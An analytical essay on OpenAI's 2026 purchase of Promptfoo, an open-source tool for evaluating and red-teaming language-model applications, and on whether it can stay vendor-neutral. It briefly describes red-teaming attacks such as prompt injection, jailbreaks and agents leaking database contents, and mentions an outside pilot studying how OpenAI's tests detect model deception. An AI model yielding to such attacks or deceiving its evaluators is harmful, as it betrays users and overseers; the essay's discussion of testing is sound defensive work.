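# Open-source licensing and vendor neutrality at Promptfoo after OpenAI's acquisition

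## What Promptfoo does and what OpenAI bought

Promptfoo is an open-source tool for testing applications built on large language models. Developers use it to check whether an application gives acceptable answers, look for security failures, and compare models from different companies on the same task. In March 2026 OpenAI bought the San Francisco company behind it. OpenAI sells some of the models that Promptfoo's users compare, so it has an interest in the results.

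OpenAI and Promptfoo's founders have promised that the tool will stay open source and keep supporting other companies' models. People disagree about whether it can also stay vendor-neutral. A test tool is vendor-neutral if it treats all developers' models alike in support, defaults, scoring and data handling. Even if nobody falsified a score, a tool would lose its neutrality if it supported a rival's new model late or had a default setting that happened to suit its owner's models.

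### How a comparison works

An evaluation, or eval, is a set of test inputs for a model or application, with rules for scoring the outputs. Promptfoo users describe an eval in a configuration file. The example file in Promptfoo's *Getting started* contains prompts, providers and test cases. "Provider" is Promptfoo's word for a source of model outputs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a model on the user's own computer. Each provider takes up one line. Promptfoo's *Anthropic* documentation page shows that a line for a Claude model can begin with "anthropic:messages:", and its *Google Vertex* page shows that a line for a Gemini model on Google's cloud begins with "vertex:". To add a competitor to the comparison, a user adds a line and, in most cases, an access key from that company.

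Suppose an online shop wants a model to answer its customers. Its prompt tells the model that the shop accepts returns for 30 days, and leaves a blank for the customer's question. The developer writes two test cases. In the first, the customer asks whether a kettle can go back after 45 days and wants only YES or NO; the developer sets an exact-match check for "NO". In the second, the customer reports that the kettle arrived broken and asks what the shop will do. Many different answers would be acceptable there, so the developer writes a rule in plain English, "offers a refund or a replacement", and leaves the decision to a grader, a language model that decides whether an output passes. Promptfoo sends both questions to all three providers and lays out the answers side by side. With invented answers, the table might look like this:

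| Test | OpenAI model | Anthropic model | Google model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return after 45 days? Exact match with "NO" | "NO": pass | "No, the 30 days are over.": fail | "NO": pass |
| Broken kettle. Grader applies the rule "offers a refund or a replacement" | "We will refund you in full.": pass | "We will send a new kettle today.": pass | "We will credit your shop account.": fail |
| Tests passed | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

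In the first row, a few lines of ordinary code compare the answer with the expected text, character by character. The Anthropic model gave the right information but failed because it added a sentence. Anyone who applies this check to the same answers will get the same verdicts, though it may seem harsh. The second row depends on the grader's interpretation of the rule, and this grader did not count shop credit as a refund. Another grader might have accepted it, and the Google model would then have tied with OpenAI's for first place. A grader from one of the three companies in the table may also show self-preference, scoring its own family of models higher than their quality warrants, which would affect the comparison.

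Developers cannot always avoid graders. In its guide to building evals, Anthropic calls checks by ordinary code the best method where a task allows them, because they are fast and reliable, but adds that many tasks do not. Real test suites mix code checks and graders. The programmer Simon Willison has described running one about food stamps in the United States, with access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini. One question is whether a person with a drug felony conviction can be eligible in Kentucky, and code checks the answer for the word YES. Another comes from someone whose application was rejected because their income was too high, and a grader checks that the answer mentions an appeal or a fair hearing.

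Promptfoo's other main use is red teaming, which means testing an AI application with hostile or misleading inputs to find failures before release. The model or application being tested is called the target. In the kettle example the targets are three bare models, but a red-teaming target is more often a finished product with instructions, a database and connections to other software. Promptfoo contacts the target through its chat window or programming interface and acts as an attacker. According to Insight Partners' *How Promptfoo is restoring trust and security in generative AI* (2025), the software records an attack that works, analyses why it worked, and uses the result to refine the next attempt. Insight Partners was an investor in the company, but the process it describes is not unusual for automated security testing.

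Some of the attacks are well known, such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) and jailbreaks (wording that gets a model to break its safety rules). Others matter only to a particular business. When Promptfoo announced its first funding, it gave the examples of an AI that promises customers free cars, a service agent that reveals database contents, and a homework tutor that gives political opinions.

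### The free tool and the paid platform

Promptfoo is an open-core business, meaning it gives away a basic open-source product and sells proprietary features and services around it. The command-line tool and code library are free under the MIT licence, a permissive licence that lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the code if they keep the copyright and licence notice. According to the price list in Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes*, this free version includes all evaluation features and all providers, so a developer who only wants tables like the one above does not need a paid plan.

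The paid Enterprise plan adds features that large organisations want: continuous monitoring, a central dashboard for security and compliance, controls over which employees can see and change what, and guaranteed support. Promptfoo runs this version on its own servers. A second paid version, On-Premise, runs on the customer's infrastructure and can be isolated from outside networks. After a red-teaming scan, the software produces a report that, according to Sacra, matches each weakness to a fix and includes the attacks that exposed it. Promptfoo's comparison of the versions lists red teaming, suggested fixes, result sharing and programmatic access as limited in the free version.

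Promptfoo limits red teaming to 10,000 probes a month, where a probe is one request to the target. The company says the limit exists because some tests need a language model to invent attacks and grade the target's replies, and running that model costs money. Enterprise customers can buy more probes. The limit is one place where users of the free tool encounter Promptfoo's hosted service, which runs on its owner's servers instead of the user's machine. OpenAI has owned the service since the purchase.

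### The company and the sale

Ian Webster started Promptfoo as a side project while an engineer at Discord, the chat service. Insight Partners dates the idea to 2022, when Webster began to lead a team that brought language-model features to about 200 million users. His security tools were designed to find faults in code and were little help with a system that could misbehave in response to an ordinary sentence. He worked on the project alone for about two years. Then he was joined by Michael D'Angelo, a longtime friend and former head of machine learning at the identity-verification company Smile ID, and they founded the company in 2024.

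Promptfoo raised its first $5 million that July in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. A year later Insight Partners led a second round of $18.4 million, which brought the total to $23.4 million. In *Promptfoo Raises $18.4M Series A to Build the Definitive AI Security Stack*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, described a future in which software would automatically evaluate and red-team every new model, prompt or tool connection, then either block it or pass it with a signed safety report. They wanted Promptfoo to be that software. By the time of the sale the company had grown to 23 people.

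OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo, subject to the usual closing conditions. In a line dated 16 March on the project's front page, Promptfoo announced that it had joined OpenAI.

Neither side disclosed the price, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) noted on the day of the announcement. The valuations in the press are from Promptfoo's 2025 funding round, so they don't show what OpenAI paid. They also differ, although both come from the data firm PitchBook. SecurityWeek, in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, reported $86 million after a round of $18.4 million. Security Boulevard, in *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents*, reported $119 million after a round of $22 million. The lower figure fits better with the founders' account of the round.

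OpenAI's stated purpose was to put Promptfoo's technology into OpenAI Frontier, a platform it had launched on 5 February. Frontier lets large companies build, deploy and manage AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in several steps and operates other software. *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises to power apps* (Goldman, 2026) calls it OpenAI's most aggressive move yet into the corporate market and gives Salesforce and Workday as examples of the software its agents can run. The first customers included HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber. Frontier connects agents to a company's data, gives each one an identity and a set of permissions, and has its own evaluation layer.

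OpenAI (2026) announced in March that Promptfoo would add automated red teaming for prompt injections, jailbreaks, data leaks, misuse of tools and breaches of company policy; security checks earlier in the development of agents; and records of testing for auditors and regulators. OpenAI did not mention comparing its models with those of its competitors. Judging by this description, OpenAI wanted a security product and the people who had made it, and acquired the comparison tool as part of the deal.

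However, the two are hard to separate. When OpenAI (2026) launched Frontier, it said that customers could use the platform to manage their own agents, OpenAI's, and those from other vendors. If Promptfoo's tests become a standard part of the platform, OpenAI's software will presumably look for weaknesses in agents that compete with OpenAI's. The founders also expect to work closer to the models than before. Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that they would build their technology into OpenAI's "model and infrastructure layers".

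### How many developers use it, and at which companies

News reports of the sale gave two sets of usage figures that seem to contradict each other. The Next Web, in *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, reported that Promptfoo was used by more than 125,000 developers and over 30 companies in the Fortune 500, the list of the largest American companies by revenue. OpenAI's figure was over 25% of the Fortune 500, which is at least 125 companies. Most of the difference comes from the dates of the figures. The lower Fortune 500 count dates from the July 2025 funding round, when the published figures were already inconsistent. The press release, Insight Partners' *Promptfoo Raises $18.4 Million Series A to Build Definitive AI Security Stack* (2025), gave just over 100,000 developers, and the founders' post gave both "more than 30" and "40+" Fortune 500 companies.

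| Date | Developers | Fortune 500 companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | over 25,000 | not given | Promptfoo |
| July 2025 | over 100,000 | more than 30 | Insight Partners |
| July 2025 | over 125,000 | more than 30, or 40+ | Webster and D'Angelo |
| December 2025 | more than 200,000 | over 80 | Insight Partners |
| March 2026 | more than 350,000 ever; 130,000 active each month | more than 25% (at least 125) | Webster and D'Angelo |

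All of these numbers come from the company or its investor, and they do not all measure the same thing. The founders' 2025 post describes the 125,000 developers both as users of the tool and as people who have downloaded it. The 350,000 reported in March 2026 includes anyone who has ever used it, so the 130,000 monthly active users are a better guide to its current reach. The founders' 2025 Fortune 500 count covered companies that ran the platform "in production", while their 2026 count covered companies where teams "rely on it", which could include a single team using the free version. None of the figures counts paying customers. About 22,000 users had starred the project on GitHub, which hosts the code, by June 2026, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. This is independent evidence of wide interest.

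Promptfoo's users include OpenAI's competitors, although the evidence is much better for Anthropic than for Google. The short description on the project's GitHub page included the words "Used by OpenAI and Anthropic", and Promptfoo kept them there after the sale. Anthropic's name also appeared in the 2024 funding announcement and, beside Microsoft's and Shopify's, on an older version of Promptfoo's home page, *Secure your AI from prompt to production*. *Prompt evaluations*, one of the five courses Anthropic publishes for developers, has nine lessons, and several of them teach Promptfoo by name, including one on evals with a grader.

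It is much less clear whether Anthropic relies on Promptfoo to test Claude before release. The founders wrote in 2025 that "foundation model labs" used it for such testing, but did not name the labs.

The Next Web reported that Promptfoo's website listed teams at Google as well as Anthropic. The older home page does not name Google as a user, and Google is not on Promptfoo's list of companies that teach the tool in their courses, which names OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and IBM. However, Google Cloud itself publishes sample code that uses Promptfoo to run tests for customers who are moving from one Gemini model to a newer one. The sample uses the same kind of exact-match check as the kettle example. It does not show how Google tests Gemini for itself.

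## The case that OpenAI's promises are enough

People who think Promptfoo is safe under OpenAI cite promises by OpenAI and the founders, and reasons to expect OpenAI to behave well regardless of what it promised. The promises appeared in several places around the time of the sale, and their wording differs.

### What OpenAI and the founders promised

OpenAI promised very little in its formal announcement. It wrote that "we will continue building the open-source project" while developing Frontier, but didn't mention a licence or other companies' models. Its firmest commitment in its own name was a post on X, where it promised that Promptfoo would stay open source "under the current license", which is the MIT licence. The Next Web reported that OpenAI also promised to keep supporting existing customers.

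The promises about neutrality came from the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, who wrote that they would maintain the free tool for "any AI model or application" and that it would continue to support "a diverse range of providers and models". D'Angelo added on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, that the code repository would stay public under the same licence, that the team would keep reviewing outside contributions, and that releases would continue. Promptfoo states in its README, the repository's introductory page, that the tool "remains open source and MIT licensed". This describes the current code and does not cover later versions.

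These statements don't specify how long the promises last or how many people will work on the free tool. They also don't set up a governing body with members from outside OpenAI, guarantee equal treatment for rivals' models, or give users a remedy if OpenAI breaks its word. TinyFish's *OpenAI Buys Promptfoo*, an article in a company newsletter, pointed out that OpenAI had announced no "governance firewall" between the open-source project and its enterprise product.

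The missing guarantee of equal treatment matters most for comparisons. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each release a model with a new feature on the same day, and Promptfoo supports OpenAI's feature at once but Anthropic's six weeks later. This would break no promise, because the tool would still be under the MIT licence and support a diverse range of providers. But a developer who compared the two models during those six weeks would be testing Anthropic's without its new feature.

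In *Deprecations*, OpenAI commits to giving at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to act faster. It could have promised Promptfoo's users similar notice of any change to the licence. But the founders' earlier promises were just as loose. When Promptfoo announced its first funding in 2024, Webster wrote that the company remained "deeply committed" to its open-source roots, and he gave no period or staffing level either. At that time, however, Promptfoo did not belong to a developer whose models its users were comparing.

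### What they have said since

Promptfoo has repeated its assurances since the sale without adding to them. By May 2026, its company profile, *Securing the Future of AI*, said that the tool "remains open source", and by August Promptfoo was telling journalists that it "continues as an open-source AI security project". Neither statement names a licence. A user's copy of the repository from August has the same sentence about the MIT licence that Promptfoo added to the README in the spring.

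OpenAI made a more significant statement on 3 June, when it announced that it was winding down Evals, its own evaluation service, and recommended that customers move to Promptfoo (OpenAI, 2026). Under OpenAI's timetable, existing evals became read-only on 31 October, and the service was due to shut down on 30 November. OpenAI now has a practical reason to keep Promptfoo working, because it has sent its own customers there. Before it had any stake in Promptfoo, OpenAI also called the tool "really powerful" in a 2024 session of its Build Hour series, which Promptfoo quotes.

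The June guide still contains no promise about neutrality or duration. OpenAI also gave Evals customers just under six months' notice before the planned shutdown, which shows how quickly it can drop a testing product. Customers are in a better position with Promptfoo because they can keep a working copy of the free tool if OpenAI stops maintaining it.

### Users could take the code elsewhere

Supporters answer the gaps in the promises mainly by pointing out that the MIT licence allows anyone to start a fork, an independent project built from a copy of the code. The news site AI Productivity predicted that if Promptfoo began to favour OpenAI's products or became closed source, "the community will fork it fast". On this view nobody needs to trust OpenAI, because if it mistreated the project it would lose users to a version it did not control, and the prospect of that loss might be enough to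 restrain it.

Copying the code is easy, but keeping a copy useful takes much more work, because model developers constantly change their products and somebody has to keep up with all of them. TinyFish put the number of providers at more than 60 and argued that a fork could take the code but less easily the contributors or the large corporate users. Promptfoo's engineers, who presumably know the code best, went to OpenAI with the company.

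The Next Web counted over 248 contributors to the code in March, and Promptfoo reported over 278 by May. These totals probably include employees and people who made one small correction, so we can't tell from them how many contributors could run a rival project.

A fork therefore seems a good defence against a drastic change. If OpenAI closed the code, companies that depend on Promptfoo would have a strong reason to pay for an alternative. They seem less likely to take on years of maintenance because of an unhelpful default setting or late support for a new model, which are more likely ways for the tool to lose its neutrality.

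### OpenAI can make the tool better

The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, argued that selling to OpenAI would give them more resources, along with access to research on models and on inference, the process by which a trained model produces its answers. They called the sale the "fastest and most impactful path forward". In OpenAI's announcement, Webster added that testing had become harder and more important as agents gained access to real data and systems.

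This is plausible, since OpenAI can spend far more than Promptfoo's investors did. People who build models may also know about weaknesses that an outside tester would take months to find. Some attacks that exploit those weaknesses would probably work on other companies' models too. If so, OpenAI could help every user of the free tool by releasing them.

However, OpenAI has not said how much of the extra money and staff time will go to the free tool. The three improvements in OpenAI's announcement were all for Frontier. Ashley (2026), in *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises*, expected the team to continue its work inside Frontier. Ashley, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, generally favoured the deal.

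Better access to OpenAI's models could also make Promptfoo less even-handed. The founders gained a closer view of those models and announced no similar arrangement with Anthropic or Google. If Promptfoo's tests became more thorough for OpenAI's models than for the others, comparisons would be uneven even if the tests of other models had not gotten worse. This would not necessarily favor OpenAI, because more thorough attacks find more failures and might make its models look less secure than its rivals' models.

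### Customers would leave a partial tool

OpenAI also has commercial reasons to keep Promptfoo neutral. Many companies use models from several developers, and the founders gave this as their reason for continuing to support a range of models. According to OpenAI's *Evaluate external models*, customers of its Evals service could already test other companies' models as well as OpenAI's, in some cases without a separate access key. A security test in Frontier would also be worth less to customers if it handled other vendors' agents badly.

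In Futurum's research, 78% of chief information officers named governance, compliance and data security as the top barriers to using AI more widely. Ashley concluded that OpenAI bought Promptfoo to remove an obstacle to sales, since companies hesitate to use agents until they can test them. If that is right, OpenAI needs cautious companies to believe the test results, and it would risk a great deal by skewing them for a small advantage in a comparison table. I find this the most persuasive of the supporters' arguments because it depends on OpenAI's interests rather than its goodwill.

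Even so, Ashley advised companies that use Promptfoo with several providers to assess their risk of lock-in now. He expected OpenAI to face pressure to restrict support for other models as it develops Frontier commercially. Futurum does business with many technology companies, including some of those Ashley discusses.

Customers who wanted to leave Promptfoo could switch to another open-source tool. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists nine others, including garak from NVIDIA, PyRIT from Microsoft, and Inspect from the UK government's AI Security Institute. But few of them are a straightforward replacement. The index recommends Promptfoo to developers who want evals and red teaming in one open-source tool, garak for scanning a model for weaknesses, and Inspect for general evaluations. NVIDIA and Microsoft also develop their own models, so a customer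 who switched to one of their tools to avoid a conflict of interest might face another.

Moving takes work as well. OpenAI warns in its guide for customers leaving Evals that some scores may differ in another system, and that developers should check any grader they recreate before relying on it. A company leaving Promptfoo would face the same problem with every test that uses a grader. It would also first need to notice that something was wrong, and a company that compares models only with Promptfoo has no other results to show that Promptfoo's are biased.

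### Anyone can inspect the code

Openness might solve that problem, since outsiders can check the code for bias. In the 2024 funding announcement, Promptfoo argued that the best evaluation tools would rest on "transparency and interoperability" and contrasted these with proprietary lock-in. Because the repository is public, anyone can see what the free tool sends to a model and how it decides whether a response passes. OpenAI's competitors have the skill to check this and a strong motive to publicise any bias they find.

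Suppose somebody changed the exact-match check from the kettle example to allow extra words, but only in answers from OpenAI's models. The change would need a line of code that treated OpenAI differently, and anyone who read that line would understand what it did. A user could also run the old and new versions on the same saved answers and see the verdict change. Such crude tampering is unlikely because OpenAI would be taking a large risk with its reputation for very little gain.

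Inspection works less well for subtler problems. Outsiders cannot read code that runs only on OpenAI's servers. When a grader is used to judge whether shop credit counts as a refund, the public code shows the grader's instructions but not the reason for its verdict. And if Promptfoo's staff never get round to supporting a rival's new feature, the public code will contain nothing suspicious.

### Who welcomed the sale

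Promptfoo's investors praised the deal in statements that Webster and D'Angelo published with their announcement. Ganesh Bell of Insight Partners called the product "category-defining". Zane Lackey of Andreessen Horowitz praised the team for "building in the open" and earning the trust of developers and companies. Neither mentioned the future licence or support for other developers' models.

Both firms had a financial interest in the sale as investors, and the law firm Willkie (2026) announced that it was representing Insight Partners as a seller. Investors can be expected to be pleased with a company they have backed, so the two firms' statements are little help in judging whether Promptfoo will stay neutral.

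Some users welcomed the news in the Hacker News thread where D'Angelo answered questions about the project's future. They had no obvious stake in the sale price, though people who depend on a free tool have reason to welcome continued funding. The thread had only 28 points and seven comments, too few to show what developers in general thought. Promptfoo's press page also carries praise from Anthropic, but it dates from 2024, when Promptfoo was still independent.

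## The case that a model developer should not own the test

Developers adopted Promptfoo because they saw it as the common property of its users, with no single vendor in charge, according to The Next Web. Among critics of the sale, TinyFish wrote that "neutrality was the product", and a Hacker News commenter feared that teams using other companies' models would "lose their independent testing tool".

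Most of the critics' claims are predictions about how OpenAI will treat the tool, and they could be wrong. One claim would hold even if OpenAI never interfered, because it concerns what a customer or regulator can conclude from a test owned by the company that sells the model.

### OpenAI gains when its models look better

Companies use Promptfoo to help them choose a model, and OpenAI sells one of the candidates. In the kettle example, a single verdict about shop credit determined whether OpenAI's model came first or tied with Google's. A company with two close candidates could award a large contract on an equally small margin.

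The blog post *OpenAI Acquired the Auditor* (2026) compares the purchase to an audit firm buying a stake in a company it audits. The reverse comparison would be closer, since here the client has bought the auditor.

TinyFish made the same comparison at more length in another issue of its newsletter. More than half the fees the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, were for work other than auditing, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. Credit-rating agencies took their fees from the companies whose debt they rated, and gave inflated ratings that seemed fine until the 2008 financial crisis. TinyFish argued that nobody needs to act in bad faith for this to happen, because commercial incentives gradually change what gets examined. Both industries later came under outside oversight, and TinyFish pointed out that no equivalent body oversees AI evaluation.

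The comparison is imperfect because investors relied on Andersen's opinion without seeing Enron's books, whereas a Promptfoo user can read every answer in the table and disagree with the verdict. A careful user would be hard to deceive about two kettle questions, but easier to deceive about 5,000 test cases, when few people read more than the totals. Deception would be easier still if nobody had written the important test.

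### The owner decides what to test

TinyFish worried most about those missing tests. The newsletter argued that "whoever owns the evaluation tooling shapes what counts as worth evaluating," and considered this influence subtler than skewed results and harder to detect from outside.

A developer who runs a red-teaming scan relies heavily on attacks that Promptfoo's team chose to build. The team might know of two weaknesses that its scans miss, one common in agents built on OpenAI's models and the other in agents built on Gemini, but have time to write only one test at first. If it starts with the Gemini test, scans will report more failures in Gemini agents. Those failures will be real, but a customer comparing the two kinds of agent will be misled until the team writes the other test.

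Critics object that OpenAI has a financial interest in which test Promptfoo writes first. An independent company would also have to choose, and might choose badly. OpenAI's interest doesn't mean the choice will favour it, because its engineers know most about their own models' weaknesses and may find tests for those the easiest to write.

Default settings raise a similar problem, because many users never change them. TinyFish noted in March that the default grader for red teaming "already runs on GPT-5", an OpenAI model. Promptfoo's founders made that choice while the company was independent, presumably for ordinary technical reasons, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI has influenced the tool. But if a different company's model became the better grader, Promptfoo's team would now have to replace its owner's product with a competitor's.

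### OpenAI could learn how customers test rival models

AI Productivity wrote that the purchase gave OpenAI "a direct line into how companies evaluate AI safety". The article did not explain how OpenAI might use this, but a competitor would understandably worry.

A serious eval contains a lot of commercial information. The configuration file lists the models a company is considering, the prompts contain the instructions for its product, and the test cases show which mistakes it most wants to avoid. The results show where each model failed. If OpenAI could read the evals of a few hundred companies that had compared its models with Claude, it would know which tasks Claude did better on and could use that information to train its next model or brief its sales staff.

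None of these critics offered evidence that OpenAI does this, and the way most people use the free tool limits the opportunity. TinyFish acknowledged that Promptfoo runs locally by default. Langfuse, a competitor, describes the results as local files that users can choose to share through Promptfoo's website or their own sharing server. The worry is more serious for customers of the Enterprise plan, which runs on Promptfoo's servers, and for anyone who uses the hosted service for red teaming.

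### Users of other models may get the weaker tool

OpenAI bought Promptfoo mainly for Frontier. In *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo for Agent Security*, the research firm Sacra took the deal as a sign that OpenAI wants security to be part of its product, so that cautious customers don't have to buy a separate tool later. Critics fear that the best testing will end up inside Frontier, while people who use Claude, Gemini or a model on their own computer keep a command-line tool that improves more slowly.

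TinyFish criticized the sale but gave a good argument for integration. It argued that most teams skip red teaming because it happens outside their normal work, so a platform that tests agents automatically would lead to more testing. It added that independence has little value when evaluation is something "most teams never get around to". If so, companies that build on Frontier will be safer. The benefit to everyone else depends on how much of the work OpenAI also puts into the free tool.

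At the time of the sale, it was unclear how Frontier would treat other companies' agents. OpenAI had said the platform could manage them, but TinyFish reported that analysts had found no technical documentation explaining how Promptfoo's tests would apply to agents built on competing models. This objection came before OpenAI had combined the two products.

The free tool could also come to favour OpenAI's models without anyone deciding that it should. In June, OpenAI directed the customers of its own Evals service to Promptfoo and advertised a Promptfoo plugin for Codex, its coding agent. Many of those customers presumably use OpenAI's models more than anyone else's. They will report bugs and ask for features, and a team that responds to its users will spend more of its time on OpenAI's products. This seems to me more likely than deliberate sabotage to make the tool uneven, and the founders'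 promise to support "a diverse range of providers" would not prevent it.

### Buyers may distrust fair results

All the predictions above may be wrong, and Promptfoo may remain as even-handed as it was in 2025. *OpenAI Acquired the Auditor* argued that even then, the tool's results would have lost some of their value. Before the sale, a company could tell a regulator or a large customer that it had tested its OpenAI-based product with an independent tool and found no critical weaknesses. Now it has to say that it used a tool belonging to OpenAI. The tests may be identical, but they are less persuasive to someone who already doubts the product.

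Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* applied the same idea to sales. It judged that "the real risk is procurement trust, not product compatibility", because Promptfoo still worked with all the major providers. Sacra expected the choice of tool to move from developers, who value convenience, to security and procurement staff, who look at the supplier's interests. A company that buys only from OpenAI might be content with the security features bundled into Frontier, but one that also uses Claude and Gemini would have a reason to prefer a supplier that doesn't sell its own model.

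This argument doesn't depend on any misconduct by OpenAI, and I think it is the critics' best. But it makes Promptfoo's earlier results seem more independent than they were. Companies usually used Promptfoo to test their own products. They chose the test cases, decided when to stop, and had an obvious interest in passing. A sensible regulator would have asked about those choices before asking who owned the software, and should still do so.

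The loss of trust also varies with the type of check. Who owns the tool hardly matters for an exact-match check, because anyone can repeat it. A clean red-teaming report is harder to verify, because the reader has to believe that the software tried the right attacks. Red-teaming reports are also the ones companies are most likely to show to outsiders, and red teaming is the part of Promptfoo that OpenAI most wanted.

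Sacra wrote that companies "may" come to see Promptfoo as biased, but it named no customer that had left or refused to buy.

### Analysts and competitors have said little

None of the three security analysts in CSO Online's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to strengthen AI agent security testing* (2026) is quoted objecting to the deal or asking who should own the tests. Sakshi Grover of the research firm IDC said that systematic testing for problems such as prompt injection had become essential, and Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research called red-teaming and evaluation tools "the new table stakes". Keith Prabhu, the founder of Confidis, expected AI developers to test earlier in development, as other software developers already do. Futurum's Ashley came closer to the ownership question with his advice about lock-in, but he supported the deal overall.

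Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have commented publicly on the sale. AI Productivity observed that a direct rival now owned part of their customers' security infrastructure, which would give them a reason to complain. Their silence isn't an endorsement. They may have decided that a complaint would only advertise OpenAI's product, or they may depend on Promptfoo too little to care.

The published criticism comes mostly from a company newsletter, a blog, a research firm and a few developers. The merit of their arguments doesn't depend on who makes them, but there is little sign so far of wider opposition.

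### OpenAI's rules for outside assessors

OpenAI has itself argued for independent testing. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments help to validate safety claims and "protect against blind spots". *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company to examine its models and safeguards. OpenAI's protocols for these organisations include a section on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which are usually minimum gaps between working for a company and assessing it, or the other way round.

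Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the nonprofit research lab's six-week study of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and can screen them for conflicts of interest. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

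Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are similar. They also bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Neither OpenAI's announcement of the Promptfoo purchase nor the founders' post contained comparable rules. The table below compares the Transluce pilot with what OpenAI and the founders set out for Promptfoo at the time of the sale.

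| | Transluce's pilot | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Independent nonprofit | OpenAI |
| Conflicts of interest | OpenAI can screen the assessors | No rules announced |
| Control of findings | Transluce, subject to redactions | Each user controls their own results |
| Disputes | OpenAI executives, then a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | No procedure announced |

Promptfoo gives testers more control over their findings than the pilot did. A developer who uses the free tool to find a fault in an OpenAI model doesn't have to show OpenAI a draft before telling anyone.

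The rules for assessors would not fit Promptfoo exactly. Transluce reaches its own conclusions about OpenAI, while Promptfoo's team mostly supplies a tool that other people use to reach theirs. But the team picks attacks and default graders that affect those conclusions, and a conflict-of-interest policy could cover these choices.

Professional evaluators have adopted stricter ownership rules for themselves. More than 100 signatories to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asked that organisations working inside AI companies not belong to a leading AI developer or have other significant business with one. Promptfoo would not meet this condition if it were such an assessor, because OpenAI owns it.

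The forum's general standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, is less clear about competitors. It bars the company that makes a system from controlling the organisation that evaluates the system. Bak-Coleman (2026) pointed out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that it does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. If the standard applied to Promptfoo's team, OpenAI's ownership would break the rule when the team tested an OpenAI model, but would only require disclosure when the team tested Claude.

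Bak-Coleman contrasted this with American heart-disease guidelines. Under the rules for writing them, a tie to a drug company counts as relevant if the company makes a competing product. A panel member with such a tie may discuss the recommendations it affects but not vote on them. A similar rule at Promptfoo might let staff who also work on Frontier advise on how to test Claude or Gemini, but leave the decision to someone else.

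Goodfire shows how hard it is to keep testers separate from developers. Anthropic invested in the company in 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an assessor in 2026. Mowshowitz also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. If Goodfire had agreed, a second supplier of tests would have become part of OpenAI within a year.

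### What could replace OpenAI's control

The critics have written more about the problem than about solutions. TinyFish came closest to a specific demand when it complained that the free tool had no "governance firewall" around it. A written firewall could name the people responsible for the free tool, keep Frontier's sales staff away from customers' test data, and set a deadline for supporting rivals' new models. OpenAI could adopt one cheaply and without giving anything up, but it would work only as long as OpenAI chose to follow it, so an outside body would need to check compliance and publish its findings.

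OpenAI could go further by transferring the project's name, code repository and control over releases to a neutral nonprofit foundation, with a board drawn from several model developers and from users. OpenAI could still contribute code and sell its own product built on the tool, but it could not decide alone which providers the tool supports. Promptfoo's engineers work for OpenAI, however, so the foundation would need money to hire its own, or would have to rely on OpenAI's staff and hope that the board could direct them. OpenAI's competitors might help to pay, though they have not publicly offered to.

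A fork would not need OpenAI's agreement, but its maintainers would face the same costs without the Promptfoo name.

The obvious remedy for a single company is to use another tool. *OpenAI Acquired the Auditor* recommends NVIDIA's garak and Rebuff, but says that neither matches all of Promptfoo's evaluation features. NVIDIA develops its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which applications run, so the blog post is wrong to describe garak as free of an owner that makes them. Garak does at least avoid the conflict for someone testing an OpenAI product. The British government's Inspect has no such commercial owner, and neither does AgentDojo, a set of tests for prompt injection from the university ETH Zurich.

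Sacra suggested three commercial suppliers: Protect AI, SPLX and Noma Security. Buyers cannot count on a supplier staying independent. Agent Security Index lists SPLX under Zscaler, a security company that announced its purchase of SPLX in November 2025. Two more of the six commercial red-teaming platforms in the index, Enkrypt AI and Dreadnode, announced sales in 2026, to the software company Anaconda and the security company CrowdStrike. These owners have less reason than OpenAI to favour one developer's model, but a customer who left Promptfoo because its ownership changed might soon face another change.

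Competitors are trying to win Promptfoo's users. Langfuse, which sells a platform for monitoring and evaluating AI applications, publishes a detailed guide to moving an eval suite from Promptfoo. The guide lists several reasons to switch, and OpenAI's ownership is not among them. The main reason is convenience, because Langfuse stores test results next to records of how the application behaves with real users. Langfuse acknowledges that Promptfoo offers more than 30 types of ready-made checks and automatically runs every prompt against every provider, which Langfuse users have to program themselves. It also advises customers to keep Promptfoo for red teaming, which Langfuse doesn't offer.

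LayerLens' *From Promptfoo* is a four-step guide to moving to the company's own product, Stratix, and gives no reasons to switch. These guides show that competitors want Promptfoo's customers, but not that any have left. Promptfoo had almost 27,000 stars on GitHub by 9 November, up from about 22,000 in June. Stars measure interest better than use, and people who stop using a tool rarely remove them, but the increase doesn't suggest that users are leaving in large numbers.

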